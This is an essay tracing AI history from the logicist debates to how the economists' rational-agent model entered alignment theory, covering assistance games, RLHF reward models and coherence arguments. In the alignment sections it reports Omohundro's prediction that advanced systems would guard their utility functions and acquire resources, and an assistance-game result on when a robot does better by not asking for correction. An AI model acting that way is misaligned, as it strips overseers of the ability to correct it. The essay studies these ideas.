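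Papert's best argument was that looking ahead in chess differs only in degree from looking ahead in checkers. He took 7 legal moves per position as a plausible average for checkers and 30 for chess. Looking six moves ahead then means considering 7⁶ sequences in checkers, or about 118,000, and 30⁶ in chess, or 729 million, which is about 6,000 times as many. Papert complained that Dreyfus never asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million positions a second, beat the world chess champion.

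Papert's answer to the racehorse example was less complete. He pointed out that people overlook goldenrod allergies too, so a machine that sometimes misses the decisive fact is no worse than a person. This is a good reply to anyone who demands that a machine consider everything, but it doesn't explain how people so often think of the right fact in time.

### Minsky's frames

Minsky ran AI research at MIT and never doubted that machines could be intelligent. But in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974), he objected that most theories in AI and psychology built thought out of pieces too small and unstructured to explain common sense. He proposed larger units called frames, which are unrelated to the frame problem despite the name. A frame describes a typical situation, such as a child's birthday party, and includes default assumptions, such as a cake and presents. Someone who hears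 about a party assumes the defaults and corrects them as details arrive.

Minsky thought that all thinking starts with imperfect ideas and replaces them with better but usually still imperfect ones. He argued that realistic problems require approximations, which traditional logic represents poorly. He also objected that classical logic provides no way to withdraw a conclusion when new premises are added. Logicists accepted this last objection and tried to address it with nonmonotonic logics.

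Nilsson held that frames can be regarded as sets of declarative sentences, which would make them compatible with logic. Dreyfus thought that frames only moved the difficulty. He argued that a program would need further frames to recognize which frame applied, and then more frames to recognize those, as Crease (2019) recounts in *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together*.

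MIT researchers also had practical reasons for giving up on general deduction. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, a decade of experience had shown uniform search and logical techniques to be "hopelessly inefficient" on complex problems that involve a lot of knowledge. Cyc's staff later came to the same conclusion about their general theorem prover. But frames still required people to write the knowledge down, and Cyc showed how enormous that job was.

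### McDermott's argument

The journal *Computational Intelligence* published McDermott's "A critique of pure reason" in 1987, with commentaries by other researchers. Reichgelt (1987), who reviewed it, listed several people who had adopted the logicist position, ending with "indeed Drew McDermott himself".

The paper starts from the claim, which few people in AI disputed, that intelligent programs need a lot of knowledge. Logicists thought that researchers could and should write this knowledge down before they wrote the programs, so they needed a way to judge it without running a program. Logic seemed to provide one. A theorist could check a set of axioms by working out whether the conclusions a sensible person would draw could be deduced from them.

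McDermott objected that "very few interesting inferences are deductions". Suppose you find an empty soda cup and infer that somebody drank the soda. You know that drinking empties a cup, but you are reasoning backward, from the empty cup to the drinking. The conclusion is sensible, but it doesn't follow deductively, because the soda might have been spilled. The same is true of plans. People drive to the airport without having proved that they will get there, since the car might break down.

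If most inferences are like this, then a program's conclusions depend not only on its axioms but also on how it picks one explanation from several, or decides that a plan is good enough. The theorist has to describe that process before anyone can tell whether the axioms are adequate, and describing it amounts to designing the program. So researchers can't finish writing down the knowledge before they start designing the program that uses it.

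The argument would fail if some general theory did for sensible guesses what logic does for deductions. Nonmonotonic logic, which McDermott had helped to invent, was the leading candidate. But he and Hanks had found that it did not yield the conclusion everyone intended in the Yale shooting problem. The appeal to nonmonotonic logic was one of six defences of logicism that McDermott considered. Another was that a program could use a second theory, a "metatheory", to decide which deductions to make. McDermott replied that if the metatheory could do anything at all, the people writing it "might as well admit that we are programming after all".

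### The logicists' reply

McCarthy read the paper before it appeared and wrote several sets of notes on it. *Difficulties with logic approach to AI*, from his files, contains the best answer to the claim about deduction. People who have never studied geometry can see that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles by picturing it. Deductive geometry makes it possible to deduce the same conclusion. The question is therefore which inferences a machine could usefully make by deduction, even if people make them in some other way.

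This is a fair point, but it makes logicism very hard to test. Whenever an inference can't be modeled as deduction, a logicist can say that nobody has done the foundational work yet, and according to the note, that work will take many years.

McCarthy (1986), in *Logic in AI*, also discusses an example of Lifschitz's that supports McDermott. A robot tries to put block A onto block B, and then tries to put B onto block C. It can't move a block that has something on top, so if the first move succeeds, the second must fail. Let a₁ and a₂ mean that the first and second moves succeed, and let ab₁ and ab₂ mean that something abnormal affects them. The axioms are

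¬ab₁ → a₁

a₁ → ¬a₂

¬ab₂ → a₂.

Anyone would conclude that the first move succeeds and the second fails. But "if a₁, then not a₂" is logically equivalent to "if a₂, then not a₁", so swapping the 1s and 2s does not change the axioms' meaning. For every model in which the first move succeeds, there is a mirror image in which it fails for no reason and the second succeeds. McCarthy concluded that one could not determine the right answer from the models of these axioms. The program would have to track which side of the arrow each statement was on, as a logic program does, or use a notation for causes. The logical meaning of the axioms therefore did not determine what to infer, which is close to what McDermott had said.

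McCarthy was not discouraged. In *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), he reported that his group had already found two solutions to the Yale shooting problem. He admitted that nobody had yet written down what people know separately from how they use it, and blamed the lack of a general enough formalism. He called logic "the only game in town". He thought critics could beat the logicists only by finding a much better method that wasn't "just logic in disguise", and he bet that anyone who tried to express common sense in a form people could communicate would end up reintroducing most of logic.

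### Commentators who wanted McDermott to go further

Several of the commentators thought McDermott had been too gentle. In *Searching Beyond Reason*, Bobrow and Stefik (1987) compared him to a child who has worked out that there is no Santa Claus and hopes somebody will find a mistake in the reasoning. They agreed that logic can show whether a line of reasoning is sound, but pointed out that it doesn't help to find one.

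They also had practical experience of the plan to write knowledge down first. Both worked at Xerox on expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to problems such as medical diagnosis. They found that specialists leave out much of what they know because it seems obvious to them. To discover what was missing, they had to build a "stupid" program, let the specialist use it, and see where the specialist disagreed with its answers. They called writing knowledge down without testing it in use a retreat to "Aristotelian science at its worst". Leontief likewise complained that economic theorists had cut themselves off from the evidence that could correct them.

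Hewitt (1986), in *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, thought the deeper problem was contradiction. A company's managers may believe that they should raise a price because that increases profit, and also that they shouldn't because that loses customers. If a program stores both conclusions in one set of axioms, it can deduce anything. Hewitt wanted to use logic only within small, internally consistent theories, and to handle conflicts between them through negotiation and debate. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, proposed that a program should choose its inferences rationally, according to its preferences as well as its beliefs.

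These critics diagnosed the problems with logicist AI better than they predicted what would work instead. Bobrow and Stefik expected progress to come from expert systems with a suitable place for each piece of knowledge, but people would still have had to enter that knowledge. Systems that learned from large amounts of data eventually did much better, and none of these three commentaries proposed them as the main alternative.

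### Birnbaum's reply to Nilsson

Nilsson remained a committed logicist. After McDermott reviewed a textbook that Nilsson had written with Michael Genesereth, Nilsson replied in *AI Magazine* with *Response to Drew McDermott's Review of Logical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (1989). Nilsson had granted, in the essay on logic and AI that describes the box-painting robot, that successful systems would probably combine several techniques.

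In *Rigor mortis*, Birnbaum (1991) answered that essay with evidence from the logicists' own work. Green had found in 1969 that his theorem-proving planner could solve puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi only if he formulated the axioms in the right way. Two sets of axioms can be logically equivalent, yet a program may find a solution with one and not with the other. So a person who writes axioms without knowing how a program will use them may write true axioms that don't help the program find a solution.

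Birnbaum thought that logicists kept knowledge separate from its use because they feared a vicious circle, in which you can't write a program without knowing what knowledge it needs, and can't work out what knowledge it needs without having the program. He recommended starting with rough versions of the program and the knowledge and improving them together, which he said everyone did in practice.

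He also accused logicists of trying to define AI to exclude other people's work. Nilsson had written, in reply to McDermott, that AI researchers had no special claim to the study of procedures, as distinct from knowledge in the form of sentences. Birnbaum took this to imply that research on vision or controlling movement might be good computer science but wasn't AI. He described a colleague who considered Herbrand's theorem, a result in logic, one of the most important things to teach in a one-semester introduction to AI. Birnbaum warned that treating the colleague as typical would be unfair, so the story is only weak evidence that logic crowded out other subjects. Nobody seems to have surveyed AI students as Klamer and Colander surveyed economists. Birnbaum also credited logicists with persuading the field that what a program knows matters at least as much as how it searches.

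### Robots without a central model

Rodney Brooks of MIT tried to show that a machine could behave sensibly without a central description of the world. From the mid-1980s he built robots out of layers of simple behaviours, each of which connected sensors fairly directly to motors. One layer might steer the robot away from obstacles while another made it wander, and a higher layer could override a lower one. Herbert, a robot from his laboratory, roamed the offices and picked up empty soda cans, although it had no map and remembered almost nothing.

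A robot like this largely avoids the frame problem. In Brooks's view, the world is its own best model, so the robot doesn't have to infer that a soda can is still on the desk when it could look again.

Philip Agre and David Chapman, also at MIT, applied a similar idea to a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. A traditional planner would name every bee and block, track their positions, and search for a sequence of moves. Their program, Pengi (1987), used descriptions such as "the bee I am chasing", which applied to whichever bee the penguin was chasing at the time. It chose each move based on the current screen. Agre had studied Heidegger, on whom Dreyfus drew, so here a philosophical argument influenced a working program.

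These machines showed that logicists had overestimated how much explicit reasoning routine activity requires. But a robot can look again only at things that are in view, so Herbert could not have planned a trip to the airport, McCarthy's example in 1958. Layered behaviours never grew into general intelligence, though Brooks's company iRobot did sell millions of robot vacuum cleaners.

### Outsiders, insiders and working alternatives

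McCarthy said that the source of a criticism mattered to him. He wrote that logicists had to pay careful attention when an advocate of logic as prominent as McDermott published a "recantation". He hoped McDermott would describe their problems more sharply than Dreyfus and other opponents of rationalism had, or Minsky and other opponents of logic within AI. McDermott received published commentaries and detailed technical answers, whereas the response to Dreyfus was a memo calling him incompetent. Insiders were also mocked. Israel (1987), in *On McDermott's First Critique*, brought up disillusioned Communists and defrocked priests, though he added that McDermott was too reasonable to fit the type.

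Status was probably not the only reason Dreyfus and McDermott were received differently. Dreyfus had accused Simon and others of misleading the public, and some of his technical claims were wrong, whereas McDermott could point to a tiny example that any logicist could check in an afternoon. A fairer comparison would need an outsider with an equally precise result. Bar-Hillel came close in 1958, since he was a respected logician with a specific objection. McCarthy replied politely but did not change the programme.

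McDermott was received better than Dreyfus but had little more effect. McCarthy and Nilsson carried on as before. McCarthy wrote in his notes that he would pursue logic even if things were as gloomy as McDermott thought, "largely because that's what I know how to do". Newell and Simon had defended their own approach in a similar way, saying that the main evidence for it was the lack of any specific competitor.

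The competitor was neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, reports that a two-volume work on them had 6,000 advance orders when it went on sale in 1986 and later sold over 45,000 sets. In his account, researchers had clung to symbolic AI because they had no alternative, and left once they had one. McCarthy had said that only a better method could beat the logicists, so he and Dreyfus, though opponents, agreed about what would change researchers' minds. Economists similarly took up Leamer's criticism only after they had better research designs.

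Dreyfus welcomed the networks but did not claim to have inspired them. He traced them to ideas about how the brain learns, which Frank Rosenblatt had already turned into a machine in the late 1950s. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe the two approaches as rivals from the beginning. Neural networks therefore existed for most of logicism's history, but they didn't work well enough to attract many people. Minsky and Papert also discouraged research on them with a 1969 book about what simple networks could not compute. Networks later improved enormously, in large part because computers became millions of times more powerful. Papert had accused Dreyfus of ignoring computing power, which ended up helping the approach Dreyfus preferred.

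### What language models settle

Constructing Modern Knowledge's *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?* describes how admirers have recently rediscovered Dreyfus and cite him as a prophet whose career suffered because he was right. He deserves credit for one major prediction, that nobody would produce common sense by writing down facts and rules. He admitted in 1992 that he had no proof this was impossible, and nobody has proved it since, but forty years of work on Cyc did not achieve it.

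His positive account of common sense has done worse. Dreyfus held that common sense consists mostly of know-how, which people have because they have bodies, needs and feelings and are always in the middle of some activity. *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) has a chapter on the role of the body and another on human needs. Language models acquired a good deal of common sense from text alone, without a body or human needs. They may well have picked up the know-how second-hand from the people who wrote the text, who did have bodies, but that still means a machine can get common sense without living a human life, which Dreyfus's account gave no reason to expect.

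Language models also count against the logicist position. Nilsson had considered having machines store knowledge in English, and saw that this would make everything already in books available immediately. He rejected the idea because he thought English was too ambiguous and too dependent on context. Training models to handle ambiguity and context turned out to be more practical than translating human knowledge into logic.

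McDermott's argument has held up best, since language models make many useful inferences that are not deductions, and nobody wrote down the models' knowledge before building them. But he feared that without logic, researchers would have only unprincipled programming, and he did not foresee how much training could replace both. The logicists would have recognised that this change made systems harder to interpret. Anyone who knew the notation could read the advice taker's sentences and see what knowledge they were meant to represent, but researchers still struggle to work out what knowledge is encoded in the billions of numbers inside a trained network.

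## How the economists' rational agent passed into AI and alignment theory

As logicist AI declined in the late 1980s, many AI researchers turned to economics for an account of rational behaviour. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem covers only gambles with known probabilities. AI researchers mostly use the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 version, which extends the theory to choices where nobody knows the probabilities.

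### Savage's small worlds

In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) describes a decision by listing the available acts, the possible states of the world, and the consequence of each act in each state. In his example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide whether to break a sixth, which may be rotten, into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. If the cook's preferences among acts satisfy Savage's axioms, the cook behaves as if maximizing expected utility, using probabilities that an observer can infer from the cook's choices. For example, someone who would rather win £10 if the egg is rotten than if a fair die shows a six must put the chance of a rotten egg above one in six.

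Savage treated a decision as a complete plan. "Break it into the bowl" fully describes an act only once the cook has also decided whether to make toast or go to a restaurant if the omelette is ruined. He summed this up in the proverb "Look before you leap". At its extreme, the principle would require people to choose a detailed policy today for the rest of their lives, which he called "utterly ridiculous" because nobody could come close to doing it. People can't even plan a picnic this way, so they have to confine their attention to a "small world", a decision simple enough to think through completely.

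Savage could give no rules for choosing a small world and thought the choice might be a matter of judgement and experience. His theory takes this judgement for granted, but Dennett's robots lacked it.

In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, the economist Binmore (2017) complains that economists now apply decision theory everywhere, although Savage thought it ridiculous to use it outside a small world. Binmore slightly overstates what Savage wrote. Savage objected that the full analysis is beyond human powers, which leaves open whether a powerful enough machine could do it.

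But Binmore also has an argument that doesn't depend on human limits. Suppose a detective gives the butler a probability of 0.4 of being guilty, the cook 0.2 and the gardener 0.4, and then learns that the gardener was abroad. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, raises the butler's probability to two thirds and the cook's to one third, so the butler remains twice as likely as the cook. This is reasonable if the detective had already worked out what the gardener's absence would mean. If not, the news may lead the detective to realize that only the cook had a key, and to reverse the ranking. In a large world, people can't work out in advance what every possible discovery would imply. Newton had no reason to consider that a photon might be in two places at once.

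Giocoli's *From Wald to Savage* (2011) explains that Savage wanted to rebuild existing statistical methods on subjective probability and acknowledged that he had failed. Economists nevertheless made his theory their standard of rationality, and game theorists built on it in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

Savage drew on Abraham Wald, who treated statistical problems as decisions whose outcomes carry losses. In 1943 a US Navy captain complained that tests of naval shells continued for thousands of rounds after an experienced officer could see the result. Wald devised a method for deciding after each observation whether to stop testing. Minimizing a loss is now standard in machine learning. *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (Naudé, 2023) counts loss functions among AI's equivalents of a utility function, with the sign reversed.

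### Simon's objections

Herbert Simon, who worked in both fields, rejected the economists' model a year after Savage's book appeared. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he found no evidence that people facing complicated choices make the calculations the model requires. He developed the paper at RAND and the Cowles Commission, two institutions that had supported the new mathematical economics.

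In one of Simon's examples, someone selling a house decides that $15,000 is an acceptable price and takes the first offer that reaches it. Simon later called this "satisficing". An economist could reply that the seller should calculate the best price to hold out for. Suppose one offer arrives each day, each is equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and the seller has two days. The second offer will be $15,000 on average, so the seller should accept the first if it is higher than that. With three days, the seller should hold out for $16,250 on the first day. Satisficing with the right threshold is therefore a kind of maximizing, but the right threshold depends on facts that the seller may not know.

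The reduction in computation can be enormous. Simon estimated that in the middle of a chess game there are about 10²⁴ possible sequences of eight moves by each player. By searching only for positions that were clearly won, he cut the number he had to consider to fewer than 100 in each of two games he tried.

Simon also complained that the classical theory "does not tolerate the incomparability of oranges and apples". He proposed giving each outcome several scores instead of one, so that an option could be better in one respect and worse in another without any overall ranking. Savage had also considered allowing incomparable acts. He guessed that this would be "a blind alley", but thought only an enthusiastic attempt could settle the question.

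The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* dates Simon's name for his alternative, "bounded rationality", to 1957. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon recalled that prominent economists, including Milton Friedman, had been content to let others study how people actually decide, provided they did not call it economics.

### Newell's knowledge level and Doyle's proposal

Allen Newell, Simon's long-time collaborator, made rationality a principle for describing programs. *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980), an address published as an article in 1982, proposed that observers can describe a computer by its knowledge and goals, without mentioning its program. They can then predict its behaviour with one law: if an agent knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. For example, someone who knows that a chess program's goal is to win can predict, without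 knowing how it stores the board, that it will take an undefended queen.

This law does not require an agent to maximize anything. If two actions both achieve a goal, the agent may take either. Newell saw that conflicting goals and uncertain outcomes would need further principles, many of which decision theorists had already developed. But he denied that any set of principles could settle every case. His example was a short story in which a princess must signal her lover to open one of two doors. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is the princess's rival, whom he will have to marry. Newell thought that a complete account of what the princess knows and wants might still not determine which door she chooses.

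As a student, Newell had worked on game theory with Oskar Morgenstern, so he knew that economists fill such gaps by giving the agent complete preferences over every combination of outcomes. He objected in a footnote that this "actually abandons the enterprise", because the preferences then specify the action directly, when the aim was to explain it by what the agent knows about its situation.

Doyle brought economic rationality into the dispute over logic in his reply to McDermott. He treated an inference as an action that a program should take only when it is worthwhile, and he treated a default rule as a preference for making a particular assumption.

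Suppose you are about to drive to the airport and could spend five minutes checking the car. If there is a 1 per cent chance of a fault that would delay you by an hour, skipping the check adds an average delay of only 0.6 minutes, so it makes sense to assume that the car works. This explains why a sensible agent does not verify every condition on McCarthy's open-ended lists, but not how the agent recognizes that the car's condition is worth considering at all, which was Dennett's problem.

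The failure of deduction as a general theory of reasoning made room for the economists' theory. Doyle was cautious about it at first, warning in his 1987 reply that the right vocabulary for describing minds need not be purely logical or purely decision-theoretic. By 1992, he considered economic rationality "the proper framework" for deciding how to think, though he agreed with Simon that applying it directly was impractical.

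### From economic man to machina economicus

The computer scientist Michael Wellman stated the new programme most plainly in *The Economic Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (1995). He argues that every computation allocates scarce resources, since a machine that uses time and memory for one task can't use them for another. A program that records only whether it has achieved a goal can't weigh partial success against the resources used, so it needs graded preferences. This is a good argument against Newell's simple law.

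Wellman then described Newell's conception as "exactly the Bayesian view of rationality", in which an agent's beliefs and preferences need only be consistent with each other and with its behaviour. But this view normally assumes complete preferences, which Newell had rejected. Wellman mentioned Newell's additional principles, which he considered rather ad hoc, but did not mention the footnote.

Wellman cited Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, published the same year, as evidence of economists' growing influence. The book, which became the standard introduction to AI, presents the field as the study of agents that perceive their environment and act on it. A rational agent, in the book's sense, acts to achieve the best expected outcome.

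Russell accepted that no real agent can always do this. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, set out four goals that he distinguished. A perfectly rational chess player would always make the best possible move in time. One with "calculative rationality" would find that move eventually, perhaps long after the game was over. A player with Simon's bounded rationality would accept a move that was good enough. Russell preferred a fourth goal, "bounded optimality", which applies to the choice of a program instead of the choice of a move. For a machine M in an environment E, the best program is

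l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run,

where V is the expected utility of everything the program does. A bounded optimal chess program may play moves that deeper analysis would reject, but no other program for the same computer would do better on average.

Bounded optimality answers Simon's objection that agents have limited computing power, although the designer must now find the best program, which is difficult. It does not answer his objection about comparing apples and oranges, because V still puts a single number on every outcome. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found no agreed definition of a rational agent in AI. They were surprised that bounded rationality had stayed largely separate from the field. Simon helped to found AI, which makes the separation even more surprising.

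Sixty years after Simon called for a drastic revision of economic man, Parkes and Wellman (2015), in *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence*, described the aim of AI as building "a synthetic homo economicus". They called the new species *machina economicus* and expected it to fit the economists' theory better than people do. In an interview with Harvard's engineering school, Parkes called rationality "a shared construct between AI and economics".

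### How alignment theorists used the model

Alignment theorists applied the model to the machines that worried them and to the people those machines should serve. In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro used an early coherence argument to predict that advanced systems able to modify themselves would come to behave like rational economic agents. He thought they would also protect their utility functions and acquire more resources, whatever their goals.

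Marcus Hutter had already defined an ideal agent of this kind, AIXI, in 2000. AIXI treats its environment as an unknown computer program and considers every program q that could have produced its observations so far. In simplified form, it chooses the plan π with the highest value of

Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · R(π, q),

where ℓ(q) is the length of program q in bits and R(π, q) is the total reward that the plan would earn if q were the real environment. Shorter programs count for more, so a 10-bit program has eight times the weight of a 13-bit one. Hutter believed that every task requiring intelligence "can naturally be formulated as a maximization of some expected utility", in a sentence that Naudé quotes.

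AIXI takes "Look before you leap" to the extreme that Savage thought ridiculous. His objection about human limits doesn't apply to AIXI, because it is a definition rather than a design for a real machine, and no computer could run it. Its possible worlds also include only those that a computer could simulate, so none of them contains AIXI itself.

Other researchers modelled people in the same way. Reinforcement learning trains a system to earn as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning, for which Andrew Ng and Russell published algorithms in 2000, looks for a reward function that would make someone's observed behaviour optimal. Economists similarly infer "revealed preferences" from what people buy. But behaviour alone can't determine the reward function. A commuter who always cycles may enjoy the exercise or hate crowded trains. A reward of zero for every outcome would also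 fit, because it makes any behaviour optimal.

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues turned this into a game between a person and a robot, now known as an assistance game. Both try to maximize the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. Suppose the robot has a plan that is worth 10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Carrying it out without asking has an expected value of 2. If the robot asks first and the person stops the plan if it is bad, the expected value rises to 6, so the robot has a reason to accept correction.

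This result depends on how rational the person is. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 6 − 10e. When e is above 0.4, the robot does better by not asking. The robot therefore needs an accurate model of human mistakes as well as of human preferences.

Developers of language models use a simpler model of choice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of responses, and a "reward model" learns to give each response a score r. The usual assumption, from a 1952 statistical model by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, is that a rater prefers response A to response B with probability

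1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

The probability is one half if the scores are equal and 73 per cent if A's score is higher by 1. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. Some newer methods use the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model.

Suppose 60 per cent of raters always prefer a short answer and 40 per cent always prefer a long one. The formula fits these choices by giving the short answer a score about 0.4 higher, as if every rater slightly preferred it and sometimes chose otherwise by chance. A system that maximized only this score would give everyone the short answer. Kirman's objection to the representative consumer applies here, because a single set of preferences can match a group's choices even if no member has those preferences.

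### An audit of 94 alignment papers

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) measured how common these assumptions are. They started from four influential papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 that focused on aligning AI to human values. Two of the researchers read each paper and answered a list of questions about it.

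| Finding | Share of papers | How often annotators agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses utility maximization, openly or implicitly | 87% | 84% | 0.37 |
| Treats preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% | 0.47 |
| Neither defines nor describes values | 79% | 75% | 0.22 |

The last two columns refer to the question behind each finding. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance and would be 1 if annotators always agreed. Correcting for chance matters because two people who each answered "yes" at random 87 per cent of the time would still agree on about 77 per cent of papers. Smart and colleagues report average agreement of around 85 per cent, but the rates they list for 15 questions average about 70 per cent. Annotators agreed barely half the time on whether a paper treats values as fixed or changing.

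The choice of starting papers probably explains much of the 87 per cent. All four concern learning from human preferences, and Smart and colleagues acknowledge that utility maximization is inherent to learning from human feedback. Their sample is therefore weak evidence about the mathematical work of alignment theorists such as Hutter. The finding that most papers don't define values is more informative, because researchers who study preference learning can still say what they mean by "values". But the annotators' agreement was weakest on this finding.

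Smart and colleagues go too far when they argue that anyone who adopts this framework must believe that values are individual, static and reducible to one scale. Diving judges combine their marks into one score without believing that grace and difficulty are the same. One of the four starting papers, on training OpenAI's GPT-3 to follow instructions, even warned that its method captured the preferences of a specific group, mostly its labellers and researchers, not human values in general.

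### Cautions lost on the way

Savage thought his axioms could serve as a crude theory of how people behave, but he mainly used them to check his own decisions. If he found that he preferred option f to g, g to h, and h to f, he felt as uncomfortable as if he had contradicted himself, and reversed one of the preferences. Binmore recounts that Savage revised his answers to a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais after someone in Paris showed him they were inconsistent.

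Inverse reinforcement learning and reward models treat people's choices as evidence of an underlying utility function, usually with some allowance for error. This is the use of utility theory that Savage trusted less. A rater who compares two responses and moves on has no chance to notice an inconsistency, and an algorithm cannot infer from the inconsistent choices alone which ones the rater would take back.

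Naudé brought small worlds into the discussion of alignment but drew a doubtful conclusion from them. He argued that expected utility theory confines AI to narrow applications, where alignment is a less urgent concern. But engineers can train a system to earn reward whether or not Savage's conditions hold. They now train language models partly this way and let them write software and use websites, where nobody could list the possible states in advance. Savage's restriction makes alignment harder in such settings, because designers have less reason to expect a system to behave as the theory describes, or to think it should.

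## What the rational agent model rules out in an AI system

The Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu (SMD) results showed that the rationality of individual consumers rules out almost nothing about aggregate excess demand. Alignment theorists face a similar question when they assume that a single AI system maximizes expected utility. The behaviour this assumption rules out depends on how finely they describe the outcomes the system might care about.

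### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap an item for one it prefers. It starts with C and $100. It pays $1 to swap C for B, $1 to swap B for A, and $1 to swap A for C. It now has C again, but only $97, and each further round costs another $3.

No utility function fits these preferences, because u(A) would have to exceed u(B), u(B) exceed u(C), and u(C) exceed u(A). Suppes and two co-authors published the first example of this kind in 1955. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) examines whether similar examples can support all of expected utility theory. Each example is meant to show that an otherwise rational agent that violates one of the theory's requirements would, in some situation, pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance which choices it would face.

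### Utility over whole histories

The money pump seems to show that a utility maximizer can't go round in circles. But Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, points out that any behaviour at all maximizes some utility function, provided that the function can depend on the whole history of the world, including the agent's own actions. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the agent's next action, and define

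U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would do a after h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent scores 1 for each action it takes, and its total utility is the sum of these scores. No other behaviour could score more. A robot that only twitches is therefore a perfect maximizer, and so is the agent in the money pump, which scores 3 in each round and would lose a point by refusing a swap.

This works because "C and $97 after three swaps" and "C and $100 after none" now count as different outcomes, and the agent may prefer the first. People have preferences like this too. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Katja Grace, 2021) gives the example of someone who pays to travel to Paris and back. They end up where they started, but nobody has exploited them.

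The independence axiom loses its force in the same way. An agent that prefers tea to coffee, but would rather toss a coin for coffee than for tea, could treat coffee won in a coin toss as a different outcome from coffee chosen outright.

### Restrictions that restore content

The assumption of utility maximization regains content if the theorist limits what can count as an outcome. Suppose that the agent's utility depends only on what it has at the end, and that more money is always better. The three swaps then imply

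U(C, $97) ≥ U(A, $98) ≥ U(B, $99) ≥ U(C, $100),

so having C and $97 would be at least as good as having C and $100. This contradicts the assumption about money, so no utility function of this kind allows the cycle.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) applies a similar restriction to language models that make decisions about contracts. It assumes that only profit matters and infers each model's utility function from its decisions. All the functions rose with profit and showed risk aversion. This was a real but undemanding test of the assumption, because a function that fell as profit rose would have counted against it.

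Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utility depends only on the state of the world at one moment. People also care about how a state came about, for example whether someone kept a promise.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) allows many possible goals but measures how well goals of a certain kind explain the behaviour. The score is the probability of getting a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by optimizing for a randomly chosen reward function, divided by the probability of getting it by picking a policy at random. If the two origins are equally likely beforehand and a classifier gives a probability of 0.8 that the policy was optimized, its score is 0.8/0.2 = 4. In artificial worlds with ten states and four actions, the best clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state, which optimized policies did less often. A robot that only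 twitches would probably get a low score. But the score depends on which reward functions the researchers consider likely, so they must still make an assumption about goals.

Utility maximization rules out little market behavior because its restrictions on individual consumers mostly disappear when economists add up their demands. With a single AI system, the restrictions disappear instead because a theorist can keep drawing finer distinctions between outcomes until no two choices conflict.

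The remedies differ too. Economists could make general equilibrium theory testable by collecting more data, such as each person's income. More observations of an AI system's behaviour would not make the rational agent model testable, because Shah's construction already covers what the system would do after every possible history. A theorist has to assume something about what the system cares about, or learn it from another source, such as how developers trained the system.

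Consumers can use the same escape, though. In the earlier example with apples and loaves, A's purchases in two years were inconsistent with any unchanging preferences. If apples in year 1 and apples in year 2 are different goods, as they are in Arrow and Debreu's model, A did nothing inconsistent.

### The dispute over coherence arguments

According to the coherence arguments, a capable AI system will avoid needless losses and must therefore act as an expected utility maximizer. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) traces the claim to a 2007 paper by Omohundro, who said he had derived the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem "from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms". Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first alignment theorists, has defended the idea for years. Thornley quotes him suggesting a homework exercise in which students look at choices that seem to violate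 expected utility theory and work out how to "pump money from that agent".

Thornley reviewed the theorems cited for this claim and found that none of them states it. Losses don't appear in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem or in Savage's version. Dutch book arguments show that an agent whose probabilities break the usual rules will accept bets that guarantee a net loss, but they restrict only beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem connects avoiding losses with maximizing expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. The remaining arguments, money pumps, rely on further assumptions about how the agent behaves.

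Thornley's main objection concerns completeness. Suppose an agent has to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg, just as adding a dollar to one of two $10 pots would make it prefer that pot. But the agent may still prefer neither after the dollar is added. It then has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and no utility function can represent its preferences.

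The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for such agents in 1997. Suppose the agent has the egg and a dollar. It can swap both for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone. It has no preference against either swap, but if it makes both, it loses a dollar for nothing.

The agent can avoid this by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Once it has given up the egg and the dollar, it keeps the album rather than trade it for the egg alone. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it does not prefer the egg to the album. Thornley proves that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can work out what it will do later.

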